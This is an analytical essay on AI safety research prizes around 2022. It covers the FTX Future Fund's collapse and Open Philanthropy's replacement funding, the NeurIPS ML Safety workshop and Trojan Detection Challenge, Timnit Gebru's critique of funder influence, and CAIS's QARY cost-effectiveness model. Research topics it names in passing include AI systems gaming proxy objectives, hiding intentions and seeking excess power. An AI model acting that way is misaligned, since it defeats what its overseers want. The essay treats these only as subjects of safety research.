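The dates fit this account. On 27 October, Mazeika (posting as mmazeika, 2022) told entrants in *Primary Round Concluded* that the organisers had emailed the first-round winners and were still checking their submissions. The competition ended on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy, and the final rankings came out on 27 November. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* promised payment as soon as possible after the organisers announced the winners, so the prizes probably fell due when their original funder could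 no longer pay.

It is less clear why the organisers needed a replacement. Regranting was fast, and the fund had listed the grant months earlier, so the $50,000 could already have reached them. They may have received it but decided not to spend it in case somebody asked for it back, or the fund may never have sent it.

Open Philanthropy's payment probably came from its $1,433,000 grant to CAIS, which its records list under February 2023. That grant covered the philosophy fellowship, the workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for what Open Philanthropy calls "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. The Trojan challenge clearly fits this description, but it is harder to say whether the ML Safety workshop's $100,000 does.

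There are decent reasons to think the grant paid for the workshop's prizes. Its description refers to competitions in the plural, and CAIS lists two past projects at NeurIPS 2022: the Trojan challenge and the ML Safety workshop. CAIS's newsletter had also advertised the workshop's awards in a special edition on prizes and competitions, so CAIS could easily have listed them as competitions in a grant application. The workshop took place four weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and CAIS would have needed money from somewhere to pay the winners. The two sets of prizes total $150,000, about 10% of the grant, which leaves plenty for the fellowship.

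The wording also gives a reason for doubt. NeurIPS runs competitions and workshops as separate programmes, and Open Philanthropy, which used the word "workshop" elsewhere in the same description, could have used it here if it meant workshop awards. The plural might refer to the Trojan challenge's several tracks, and CAIS might have paid the workshop's winners from other donations. It still seems more likely than not that Open Philanthropy's grant covered the workshop awards, but this is an inference from one ambiguous phrase.

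It is even less clear who paid for the ECCV prizes. CAIS lists the AROW awards among its past projects, although the workshop had credited the Future Fund. CAIS staff may have recommended the regrant or helped write the conditions. If so, the "workshop on adversarial robustness" in Open Philanthropy's description could be AROW, and the grant could have replaced the $30,000 as well. But that phrase would fit many other events, and AROW took place 19 days before the bankruptcy, so the Future Fund may have paid the winners before it collapsed. The UNCV award was for another workshop at ECCV, and no later record connects it with CAIS or Open Philanthropy.

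Other contests were also exposed to the collapse. That August, the Center for AI Safety (2022) had thanked the regranting programme for funding a competition that CAIS judged and that was due to run until the end of December. The Future Fund had also committed $155,000 to MineRL BASALT, a NeurIPS competition on using human feedback to train AI systems in Minecraft. That is more than any conference grant recorded in other years.

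Charities that received FTX money before the collapse risked having to return it, because the people who manage a bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover payments it made in the period before it failed and use them to repay creditors. Neither Open Philanthropy's grant description nor the Trojan challenge's acknowledgements mentions a claim by FTX's estate against CAIS, so these sources don't show whether one affected the prizes.

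## The case that prizes draw researchers into safety work

Supporters of the prizes expected them to work in stages. A researcher would hear about a problem because it had prize money attached, then read about it and do some work in order to enter. Some entrants would win an award that their colleagues recognised, and a few would continue working on the subject afterwards. Funders and organisers made different parts of this argument in grant pages, calls for papers and forum posts.

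The argument can hold even if few entrants move into safety work. Suppose a workshop gives out $100,000, 100 researchers enter, and two move into safety because of the prizes. The prizes would cost $50,000 per new safety researcher, roughly the cost of a PhD student for a year in the US, and each may have decades of work ahead. If nobody moves, the funder has paid $100,000 for papers that mostly existed already. The case therefore depends on how many researchers move because of the prizes, a small number that is hard to observe.

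### Why the organisers thought researchers needed a push

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) claimed that very few of the technologists, machine learning researchers and policymakers who thought about AI were thinking seriously about existential safety. It believed this led to less good research and could later make safety measures harder to deploy. Oliver Z, advertising jobs at CAIS, described its goal as a world in which most machine learning researchers know the arguments about risks from AI and a significant proportion work directly on safety. CAIS used competitions and workshops, among other methods, to pursue this goal.

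CAIS illustrated the problem with a remark by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier, people in the field treated AGI as "lunatic fringe" and would roll their eyes and walk away, but that fewer did so each year. CAIS hoped that attitudes to safety could change as attitudes to AGI had. However, it thought people had become readier to discuss AGI because of more capable systems and the big labs' public relations, and a prize can supply only the publicity.

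Other evidence suggests that the field was less dismissive than this. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that a strong majority wanted the field to prioritise AI safety research. But respondents may not have planned to do such research themselves, and they may not have had existential risk in mind. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, one person's account of those conversations, mentions people who took AI safety to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. So the prizes probably had to overcome unfamiliarity with safety research on existential risk more than opposition to safety research in general.

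### Getting attention and entries

Prize money helps most with publicity, because a large sum gives organizers something to announce. The special issue of the ML Safety Newsletter that advertised the NeurIPS workshop's prizes also pointed readers to a safety course.

The organisers of these contests also turned worries about advanced AI into the kind of tasks machine learning researchers already work on. The worry that a future system might hide its intentions became the Trojan challenge. A concern about machines making moral decisions became a $100,000 contest to build models that recognise morally ambiguous situations, which is a problem in estimating uncertainty.

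Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika defend this approach in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They recommend working on "microcosms", simpler present-day problems that share important features with the harder ones they expect later. They also argue that good datasets and benchmarks make a goal concrete enough for a large community to work on. CAIS later offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks through the SafeBench competition, in eight prizes of $20,000 or $50,000.

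The publicity may have reached the wrong people. The organisers posted *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* on LessWrong, a forum whose users had discussed AI risk for years, with an explanation of how academic workshops work, which few machine learning academics would need. The post seems to have been at least partly for people who already cared about AI risk but knew little about conferences. Supporters could reply that the workshop also appeared in the NeurIPS programme, where anyone at the conference might see it, and that mixing the two groups is useful. But that is a reason to hold the workshop, and not obviously a reason to spend $100,000 on prizes.

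Researchers who know about a prize will enter only if the money is worth the effort. A finished robustness paper could already compete for the best-paper half of the NeurIPS money, so the x-risk half had the best chance of changing what entrants did. If fifty papers had included an x-risk analysis, the $50,000 would have averaged $1,000 per paper, which is generous pay for a few extra pages that most authors would probably not have written for free.

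### What an x-risk analysis contains

Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a template with fifteen questions, seven of which need written answers. The other eight are checkboxes, mostly for possible weaknesses. Under the workshop's looser rules, an author could qualify with much less.

Eight of the questions are about the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Authors explain how it might reduce existential risk, which failures it addresses directly, what it contributes indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They tick a box if their results are fragile, if the method relies heavily on human expertise or reliability, or if it makes a system less capable or less profitable. They tick another if no practical system is ever likely to do much better than people at the task.

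Six more questions cover the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy, reasoning and planning. Safety and capabilities often improve together. A more accurate image classifier, for example, tends to be better at detecting anomalies, even if nobody tried to make it safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater capability can either help or harm safety, so they want researchers to show that safety improved more than it would have by default. In practice, this means reporting a safety score alongside an ordinary performance score. The final question is for doubts and clarifications.

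One of their worked examples covers a well-known robustness paper on adversarial training, which defends a network by training it on attacks. The example connects this work to existential risk through proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as viewing time for wellbeing. An AI that pursues a proxy could find flaws in it much as an attacker finds flaws in a classifier. The table summarises the completed analysis.

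| Question for the author | Answer for the adversarial training paper |
|---|---|
| How could the work reduce existential risk? | Similar training could make proxies for human values harder to exploit |
| Which failures does it address directly? | AI systems gaming their objectives, or aggressively carrying out the wrong routine |
| What does it contribute indirectly? | Cheaper safety features, monitoring tools that are harder to fool, and a metric for other researchers to improve on |
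| What future scenario is at stake? | An AI with power over people's lives scores well on its objective without doing what people want |
| Does it improve safety more than capabilities? | Yes, since it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training much more expensive |
| How could it backfire? | Other research found that adversarial training could improve language models |
| Which weaknesses apply? | Developers have a commercial reason not to use it, and no system is likely to do much better than people at the task |

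### How writing one could change an author's next project

In the example, Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the l_p limit on changes to an image may be irrelevant to proxies. An author who had written down that weakness could naturally go on to study attacks beyond the usual limit, which was also the subject of the AROW prizes.

The guide also rates twelve research problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness gets the highest mark for importance but the lowest for neglectedness. Research on power aversion, which tries to stop models from seeking more power than they need, gets the same marks for importance and tractability but the highest for neglectedness. A robustness researcher who accepts these rough ratings has a reason to switch. CAIS later thought it plausible that the scheme had shifted entrants' subsequent research, but only slightly.

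Writing an analysis could just as easily strengthen an author's attachment to their current topic. Someone competing for money has a reason to conclude that their existing work matters, and the guide's list of indirect contributions, which runs from documentation to safety culture, is broad enough to include almost anything. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the template for five papers, two of them their own, and judged each favourably. None of the examples leads an author to drop a topic. However, the template does require authors to name a way their work could make matters worse, and the instructions encourage them to say what would change their minds.

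Prizes may draw researchers into safety work by giving them a reason to read about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Supporters of the prizes can take this as a sign that familiarity increases concern, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

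The emphasis on existential risk may also have kept some researchers away. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) warns that this framing may exclude people who are committed to AI safety but approach it from other angles. Most of the academics in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* strongly disliked alarmism. The organisers partly addressed this concern, since authors could ignore existential risk and still compete for the best-paper money. The guide is also fairly restrained. It describes many of the hazards as speculative, cites estimates of existential risk in the single digits over the next century, and takes much of its method from ordinary safety engineering.

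### Winning and carrying on

Recognising researchers takes much less prize money than attracting publicity does. DMLW 2022, a machine learning workshop held in December 2022, offered $500 for the best paper and $200 for each of two runners-up. Its winners could list a best-paper award on their CVs, just as the winners of a $10,000 prize could. The universities of Oxford and Stuttgart publicised their researchers' awards without mentioning the money.

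The award may count for little with the people who make hiring decisions. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* reports that more senior academics were more likely to dismiss the problem quickly, though its sample included only a handful of professors. Supporters can reasonably reply that a professor could be impressed by "best paper" and "NeurIPS workshop" on a CV without sharing the funder's views on existential risk. But the more an award's value depends on the conference's reputation, the less the size of the prize matters.

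A prize does not fund the years of work that funders hoped would follow. CAIS offers other support, including free use of its computing cluster for safety research and $2,000 scholarships for undergraduates and master's students who find a mentor in the field. This may be enough to get a student through a first project. An established researcher who wants to move into safety will usually need a larger grant or their employer's agreement.

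Researchers may also have moved into safety for reasons unrelated to prizes. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a personal history of arguments about AI risk, most of the field once dismissed alignment, then accepted it within a few years as a core technical problem because large language models had made the problem obvious and its solution commercially valuable. On this account, many people who entered a contest in 2022 would have worked on alignment anyway. But the new consensus did not extend to existential risk, so an x-risk analysis could still have introduced entrants to a subject that commercial work would not.

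Supporters can also argue that getting people to start safety work sooner was useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If AI is similar, a prize that brought someone into the field two years sooner could be valuable even if that person would have joined eventually. But the estimate comes from other technologies, and it is unclear what counts as early for AI.

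Open Philanthropy could also make a prize lead to something longer-lasting by getting to know the researchers. Its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* describes a $25,000 grant it recommended in March 2017 towards a $125,000 endowment, to which DeepMind, Chris Olah, Greg Brockman and Jeff Dean also contributed. The prize was for clear explanations of machine learning concepts and had no connection to a workshop.

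Open Philanthropy hoped the prize would encourage a culture of understanding machine learning systems fully, which could make harmful side effects less likely. It also wanted to find and build relationships with researchers who could think and write clearly about how these systems work. It expected these researchers to be more open to thinking about risks from advanced AI. By this reasoning, a prize can be useful even if no winner changes topic immediately, because the funder learns whom to approach later.

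That expectation could be wrong, since someone who explains a technique well may not be interested in its dangers. A funder could also find good explainers without a prize by reading what they publish, but reading wouldn't create a relationship with them. Open Philanthropy was going to administer the prize as well as help fund it, so it would probably have dealt with entrants directly.

It also published an estimate of the grant's additionality, the part of the result that would not have happened without the money. It gave a 60% chance that the prize would have run just as well without its funding, a 30% chance that it would have run at lower quality, and a 10% chance that it would not have gone ahead. Let V be the value of the prize when it runs well, and d the share of that value lost when it runs at lower quality. The expected value added by the grant is then

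0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × dV + 0.1 × V = (0.1 + 0.3d)V.

If lower quality would have reduced the prize's value by a third, the grant added 20% of V, which matches Open Philanthropy's share of the endowment. If it would have halved the value, the grant added 25%. Even if a lower-quality prize were worthless, the grant would have added only 40%. These figures cover only whether the prize took place and how well it ran. Open Philanthropy did not estimate how many of the explanations researchers would have written anyway, or how many of their authors would go on to work on AI risk.

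## The objection that funders steer research, and how recipients saw it

Supporters of the prizes wanted the money to change what researchers worked on, and critics objected to that influence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the best-known version of the objection in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which Wired published on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and nine days before the ML Safety workshop.

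### Gebru's argument

Gebru claims that research priorities follow money. She argues that the money in AI safety came from a few very wealthy people who shared an ideology, effective altruism, which was "driving the research agenda in the field of artificial intelligence". She thinks this created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She cited the NeurIPS prizes as one example and called the sum "an amount I haven't seen in any academic discipline".

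Pointing out that companies pay for research too is a weak reply to Gebru, because she had already experienced a company's power over research. According to TIME's *Timnit Gebru*, she lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. NeurIPS took place soon afterwards, and Kahn (2020), in *A.I. needs to get real*, reported that some researchers said they would stop reviewing conference papers from Google staff because they couldn't be sure the authors were free of conflicts of interest.

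Gebru later expanded on the ideological part of her argument, saying in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that her interest was mainly in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". That dispute is separate from the one about prizes, since money can distort research whatever the funders' intellectual history.

Her argument about the prizes combines complaints about who paid, how much they paid, and what authors had to write to get the money. A good reply to one complaint may not answer the others.

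### Whether the sum was unusual

The ML Safety workshop's $100,000 was an unusually large sum for a workshop. The winner of the *Best Paper Award* at SafeAI, a 2022 workshop on AI safety, received a certificate. DMLW 2022, whose top prize was $500, gave out $900 in total, less than a hundredth of the ML Safety workshop's sum. The ML Evaluation Standards workshop offered $15,000, to be shared between authors and reviewers, with money from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

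But Gebru was making a comparison with every academic discipline, and that claim is much weaker. The Turing Award, computing's highest honour, comes with $1 million from Google. In 2009, Netflix paid $1 million to a team for improving the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. But the Turing Award usually recognises decades of work, and the Netflix contest ran for almost three years. A workshop paper may be an early draft of a few pages, so Gebru could fairly answer that nobody pays this much for something so preliminary.

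The $100,000 was also split among several papers. If the best-paper money was divided equally, the two known winners received at most about $25,000 each. The number of awards in the x-risk half isn't public, but if ten papers shared it equally, each received $5,000, still ten times DMLW's top prize.

Other AI safety contests are a closer match. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a 2023 essay competition in which six entries shared $225,000. CAIS's SafeBench competition, funded by Schmidt Sciences, offered about the same amount in prizes. According to *USD250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*, benchmarks released before the competition opened could not win, so CAIS was at least paying for unpublished work. The NeurIPS workshop had no similar rule excluding finished drafts.

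| Prize | Total | Number of awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2022 workshop | Certificate only | 1 | None |
| DMLW 2022 workshop | $900 | 3 | $300 |
| ML Evaluation Standards workshop | $15,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| AROW workshop, ECCV 2022 | $30,000 | 3 | $10,000 |
| ML Safety workshop, NeurIPS 2022 | $100,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | 6 | $37,500 |
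| SafeBench | $250,000 | 8 | $31,250 |

Safety funders fairly often paid sums like this in their own contests. In 2022 they first offered them at conference workshops, where winners expected a few hundred dollars or a certificate. An academic who knew only the conferences would have found the prize startling, so Gebru's reaction is understandable.

The workshop prizes were startlingly large but may still have been too small to steer the field. They amounted to less than 0.1% of the roughly $132 million that the Future Fund had committed by the middle of 2022. If research priorities follow money, the much larger grants for laboratories, salaries and research programmes must account for most of the effect. Gebru's general claim could therefore be right even if the NeurIPS prizes had no influence, but the prizes are weak evidence for it.

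Supporters could add that a big prize is a cheap way to publicize a topic. This explains why a funder would offer one, but it also partly supports Gebru's point, because publicizing a topic is a way of setting priorities.

### Where the money came from

The most detailed work on funder influence in AI is about companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Kahn reported that a paper at a NeurIPS 2020 workshop made the same comparison, and it was probably this one.

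Tobacco companies paid for a lot of sound science. The council they set up to fund research spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on projects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. It avoided proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous and steered money towards the basic science of cancer. Scientists with such grants could do honest work on questions that suited the industry.

Abdalla and Abdalla measured how far technology money reached by checking the published CVs or websites of tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants and awards from a list of large companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money from these companies. If none of the other 118 had, the share would be 29%. Among the 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding was known,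 19 had received company money. Also counting past jobs and graduate funding raises the number to 32.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that academics have to raise money and will adjust their proposals to suit whoever has it, even if neither side intends this. They do not claim that the companies set out to control research. They also admit that four elite universities can't represent all of academia. Their study counts who received money but doesn't test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. For evidence of that effect, they rely on research in other fields.

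Their evidence on conferences covers sponsors and organisers, not best-paper prizes. NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies in its top tier of sponsors every year from 2015, and more than five in some later years. Google sponsored all three of the FAccT conferences they looked at. They also checked the organisers of every NeurIPS workshop on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019. All but one of the workshops had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company, and the organisers of the remaining workshop included the heads of AI at four big banks.

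Defenders of the safety prizes can cite these figures and ask why a philanthropy's $100,000 is worse than a company's sponsorship. This is a decent answer to anyone who objects only to the philanthropy, but it doesn't answer Abdalla and Abdalla, who want academics to take far less money from interested parties of any kind. The comparison may also describe the ML Safety workshop poorly, because the workshop had company researchers among its organisers as well as philanthropic money. Victoria Krakovna worked at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, and Nicholas Carlini worked at Google.

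A better reply is that the tobacco comparison fits these philanthropies badly. A cigarette maker gains when research fails to find harm, whereas Open Philanthropy had no product to protect and was paying people to look for dangers. But these funders were not fully separate from industry. FTX had invested about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, and *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on these funders, discusses the tension in promoting safety through the companies that build the most capable systems. A philanthropy's money can also be hard to separate from a technology fortune. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting that Eric Schmidt took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

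Critics could still compare the prizes to tobacco money for basic cancer research, and argue that funding distant or technical problems draws researchers away from harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. According to the chapter on AI risk philanthropy, the funders are unusually focused on technical issues over social ones. But the prizes could have had this effect only if the entrants might otherwise have worked on those present harms. The two groups whose announcements are public were not in that position. The Stuttgart researchers worked on estimating motion in video, and the Oxford researchers belonged to a group on control and verification.

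The prize topics were also well established. UNCV offered its $10,000 for out-of-distribution detection at ECCV in October 2022. A month later, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) listed a theoretical paper on the same problem among the conference's outstanding papers. A funder that rewards a topic also recognized by a main-track awards committee is not steering the field far from its existing interests.

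### The study that does look at prizes

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, come closest to Gebru's subject. They treat people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how the community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

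So prizes are a main part of the study, though its abstract does not single out awards at conference workshops. The research question is how a community develops and maintains itself. Answering it can show that prizes spread an idea or bring like-minded people together, but finding out whether a particular prize changed someone's research would require a comparison with researchers who were not offered it.

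In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team's project started with the FTX Future Fund and looked at who was doing AI safety work. She said the community was fairly small in 2022 but very well funded, and that its ideas would not have reached the public so fast without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. She described most of the people she interviewed as very earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists. She objected to what the money displaced, and wanted leading figures in the field to say what everyone would lose if they were wrong, including the careers people had spent on it.

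She also said the community has not distorted universities, think tanks and similar institutions, because it uses them the way they were designed to be used. Conferences, for example, invite independent groups to run workshops on neglected topics and let them find their own sponsors, so the ML Safety organisers were doing what the system allows. If the outcome is bad, the conference is as much to blame as the funder, because it set no rules on sponsors.

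Ahmed criticised the community for putting research on web forums without peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a similar worry, that researchers concerned about existential risk built their own intellectual world and may have lost some of academia's strengths. The workshop prizes instead rewarded people for submitting papers to reviewers at an academic conference, although workshop reviewing is light. Anyone who objects to both the forums and the prizes has to explain where else the community should take its ideas.

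The concentration of funding is harder to defend. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing the Ahmed study, argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Safety philanthropy was at least as concentrated in 2022. When the Future Fund failed, the Trojan challenge got its prize money from Open Philanthropy, another large funder with close ties to effective altruism. If those two funders shared a mistaken view of AI, no third funder was obviously in a position to correct it.

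*How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls critics such as Gebru natural allies and says that she and Margaret Mitchell deserve as much support as possible, while acknowledging that Gebru had dismissed longtermism and effective altruism in crude terms. Offering support to critics is generous, but support in the form of money would give the same funders influence over them too.

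### Paying authors to discuss one risk

The steering objection is strongest for the x-risk half of the prize. Most research funders favour certain topics, and nobody is surprised when a cancer charity funds only cancer research. A grant for a new detection method doesn't determine the result, because the method may fail. But the x-risk awards paid for a written argument on a subject where the funder already had a firm opinion.

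The public conditions answer part of this objection. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* stated what the money was for before authors submitted, and they could ignore it and still compete for the other $50,000. CAIS was also open about its purpose, as Oliver Z's job advertisement shows. The tobacco companies' motives for funding research, by contrast, stayed hidden until litigation uncovered them in 1998.

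Abdalla and Abdalla would not accept disclosure as sufficient. They say that in public health, disclosing a conflict of interest only tells people there is a problem, and they prefer to cut or severely limit the relationship. A milder version for a prize would be to keep the funder out of the judging, which the ML Safety workshop did not clearly do. Dan Hendrycks headed CAIS, which gave the awards. He was also one of the workshop's five organisers and co-wrote the guide to writing x-risk analyses. It is unclear whether he helped choose the winners, but an entrant could reasonably have assumed that the judges would like an analysis that followed his guide.

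The first question in the template in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* is "How is this work intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI systems?" This wording presupposes that such risks exist and that the author means to reduce them. An author who thinks the whole subject is confused has no natural place to say so until the final box for other comments. However, the template does caution that no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant to existential risk, and the workshop did not require anyone to use it.

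Open Philanthropy's essay contest shows how a funder can pay for discussion of AI risk and leave the conclusion more open. Its stated purpose was to find new considerations that could change Open Philanthropy's own views about AI timelines and risk, so a sceptic with a good argument was an ideal entrant. Under the NeurIPS rule, a sceptical analysis could technically win, but entrants were not asked for one, and no public list shows whether anyone submitted one.

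Entry was voluntary, the workshop was one of many at NeurIPS, and authors who entered could still publish their papers elsewhere. This is a good reply to the claim that the funder forced anyone to profess a belief, but a weaker one to the worry about the effect on the whole field. Each author may be happy to write three pages on existential risk for a chance at several thousand dollars, but together they can produce fifty papers that make the topic look more widely accepted than it is. Graduate students will also find the money harder to ignore than professors with large grants will.

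On the other hand, asking authors to think about the consequences of their work is normal. NeurIPS requires every main-track author to fill in a checklist that covers ethics, and it doesn't pay them to do so. Unlike the prize, which named the harm, the checklist lets authors say which harms are relevant. The objection would be much weaker if the workshop had paid for serious analysis of any major risk from AI, including the ones Gebru writes about. The organisers would then have learned which risks entrants considered important, though they would have had less control over what their money funded.

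### What the winners and their universities announced

Neither of the two public university announcements mentions a sum or a funder. The University of Oxford named the paper, the authors and the workshop, and explained the research in a sentence. The University of Stuttgart did much the same for the AROW award and included the paper's abstract.

Stuttgart's omission of the prize money is a little odd, because the university described the rewards for another ECCV success in the same notice. Five Stuttgart researchers had won a category of the Robust Vision Challenge, and the university explained that winners could present their method at a workshop and were invited to publish in a journal's special issue. AROW had advertised $10,000 per award, but the university mentioned only that the authors received a Best Paper Award. It may have thought its readers cared more about publications than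 cash, or the money may not have arrived.

Universities and labs seem to announce workshop awards without naming the sum or the sponsor, whoever pays for them, so the omission shouldn't be read as embarrassment. The Kriegeskorte Lab (2022) at Columbia University congratulated two of its members that December on a best-paper award from another NeurIPS workshop, on vision in humans and machines, and also didn't mention a sum or a sponsor.

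But the habit weakens the defence that everything was public. The call for papers, which authors read in the summer, listed the funder and the conditions. People who came across the award later, in a university notice or on a CV, saw only "best paper" and the name of a prestigious conference. Authors usually declare the grants that paid for their research, but a prize arrives after the paper is written, so they often have no natural place to declare it.

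Both notices appeared after FTX collapsed. Stuttgart published its notice on 16 November 2022, five days after the bankruptcy filing, and Oxford's refers to the 9 December workshop as past. Neither mentions the collapse or what the winners thought about the source of the money.

The people who spoke up were from the funders' side. Nick Beckstead, who had left the fund, added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) saying that the essay prizes were now very unlikely to be paid and that he was very sad about the disruption to participants. He suggested they submit their essays to Open Philanthropy instead. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews* acknowledged that many people had already put a lot of time into their entries, and promised a new contest with a smaller prize pool and different judges. Open Philanthropy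 accepted essays first published on or after 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund had announced its prize, so people who had started promptly were still eligible.

Those entrants risked more than the workshop authors did, because an essay written to change a funder's mind has few other uses, while the workshop authors still had a paper if they got no prize money. This may be one reason the workshop winners had less to say.

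Evžen Wybitul wrote the fullest account by anyone who received conference money, and he described his trip to the 2025 governance workshop favourably. He was asking donors to cover the rest of his costs at the time, so he had reason to sound grateful. His award paid for travel and did not affect what his paper argued.

### Whether the x-risk analyses lasted

Authors often revise workshop papers and submit them elsewhere. Checking whether they kept the analyses once the money was no longer at stake is one way to test whether the prize made them interested in AI safety or only got them to write the text. An analysis based on the template would be easy to spot in a later version by its numbered answers.

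It is unclear whether the winning papers kept such an analysis. The two known winners are poor test cases because they won best-paper awards, which did not require one. The relevant papers are those that won money from the x-risk half, but their titles are not public.

Even with a full list, the results would need careful reading. NeurIPS does not count appendices towards its page limit, so an author can keep an old analysis without losing space for the main paper, and it will stay in any preprint that nobody updates. Keeping the analysis would then show only that the author had no reason to delete it. Deleting it would also be ambiguous, because an author might come to care about existential risk and still cut the appendix for fear that a reviewer at the next conference would find it speculative.

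Changes to the research itself would be more informative. If a later version added experiments comparing safety gains with general capability gains, as the guide recommends, the author had probably taken the question seriously, because running experiments takes far longer than writing an appendix. The same is probably true of an author who moved the discussion of risk into the main text, where it would use up some of the nine pages.

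Some entrants had been writing papers about AI risk for years, so their analyses would have lasted with or without a prize. The useful cases are authors who had never mentioned existential risk before September 2022, wrote an analysis for the workshop, and then raised the subject again in a paper nobody paid them to write.

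## What CAIS estimated its workshop prizes achieved

In July 2023, seven months after the ML Safety workshop, CAIS tried to estimate the workshop's value. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a model, built for CAIS, of three of its programmes at NeurIPS: the workshop, the Trojan Detection Challenge and a social event. By the model's estimates, a dollar spent on the workshop produced about twenty times as much useful research as a dollar spent funding a scientist directly, but CAIS could have kept most of the benefit with a quarter of the prize money.

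These figures are forecasts. CAIS modelled each programme as if it had not happened yet, using what it knew about the real events, and did not survey the people who took part. CAIS was also judging its own work, and Dan Hendrycks advised on the project. But it published the code, and some of the results reflect poorly on its choices.

### What a QARY is

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The work also has to happen now, because later research counts for less.

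CAIS weights other people and topics relative to this standard. If a topic has a relevance of 10, CAIS would trade ten hours of adversarial robustness research for one hour of work on it. A topic that CAIS thinks has little to do with safety has a relevance of 0, so work on it produces no QARYs, regardless of quality or quantity.

For each participant, the model multiplies these weights together and adds up the result over the 60 years after the programme starts:

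Q = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

Here, s is the weight for the type of researcher and a is the researcher's ability, both fixed. The terms that can change over time are the amount of research the person does (h), the relevance of their topic (r), their productivity compared with its peak (p), the discount for later work (d) and the chance that they are still in AI (k). A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it. Dividing this by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

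CAIS starts with an invented programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Without the programme, they would all spend 60 years on topics with a relevance of 0. With it, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. Every other term is 1, so the expected gain per researcher is

1 × 1 × 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs.

The 100 researchers together gain 60 QARYs, which amounts to redirecting one person's entire career. The programme cost $100,000, so it produces 600 QARYs per $1 million.

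### How the workshop's estimate changed at each stage

CAIS then replaced the invented assumptions, a few at a time, with its best guesses about the real programmes. The table shows the result after each change. The last three columns are in QARYs per $1 million.

| Assumptions added | Workshop's total QARYs | Workshop | Social event | Trojan challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of participants | 340 | 3,100 | 34,000 | 1,800 |
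| Type of researcher | 710 | 6,500 | 77,000 | 690 |
| Ability and research topic | 5,200 | 47,000 | 394,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and the time discount | 360 | 3,300 | 29,000 | 390 |

The workshop's final figure is close to its first one, but only because two very large adjustments happen to cancel out.

CAIS put the workshop's budget at $110,000, including $100,000 for awards and $520 for the online event itself. Most of the rest was staff time. At 0.6 QARYs per participant, the 340 QARYs in the first row imply about 570 participants, or roughly $200 per person. Participants include both researchers who submitted papers and people who only attended. Anyone who watched one complete presentation counted as an attendee.

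The number of people who submit papers depends on the prize money. If A is the total prize money, N is the number of entrants, and f gives how many people would enter for a certain expected award, the model looks for the value of N at which

N = f(A ÷ N).

In the model, a bigger prize pool increases the benefit only by attracting more people. Each additional person reduces everyone else's expected winnings, so the number of people settles where the two effects balance.

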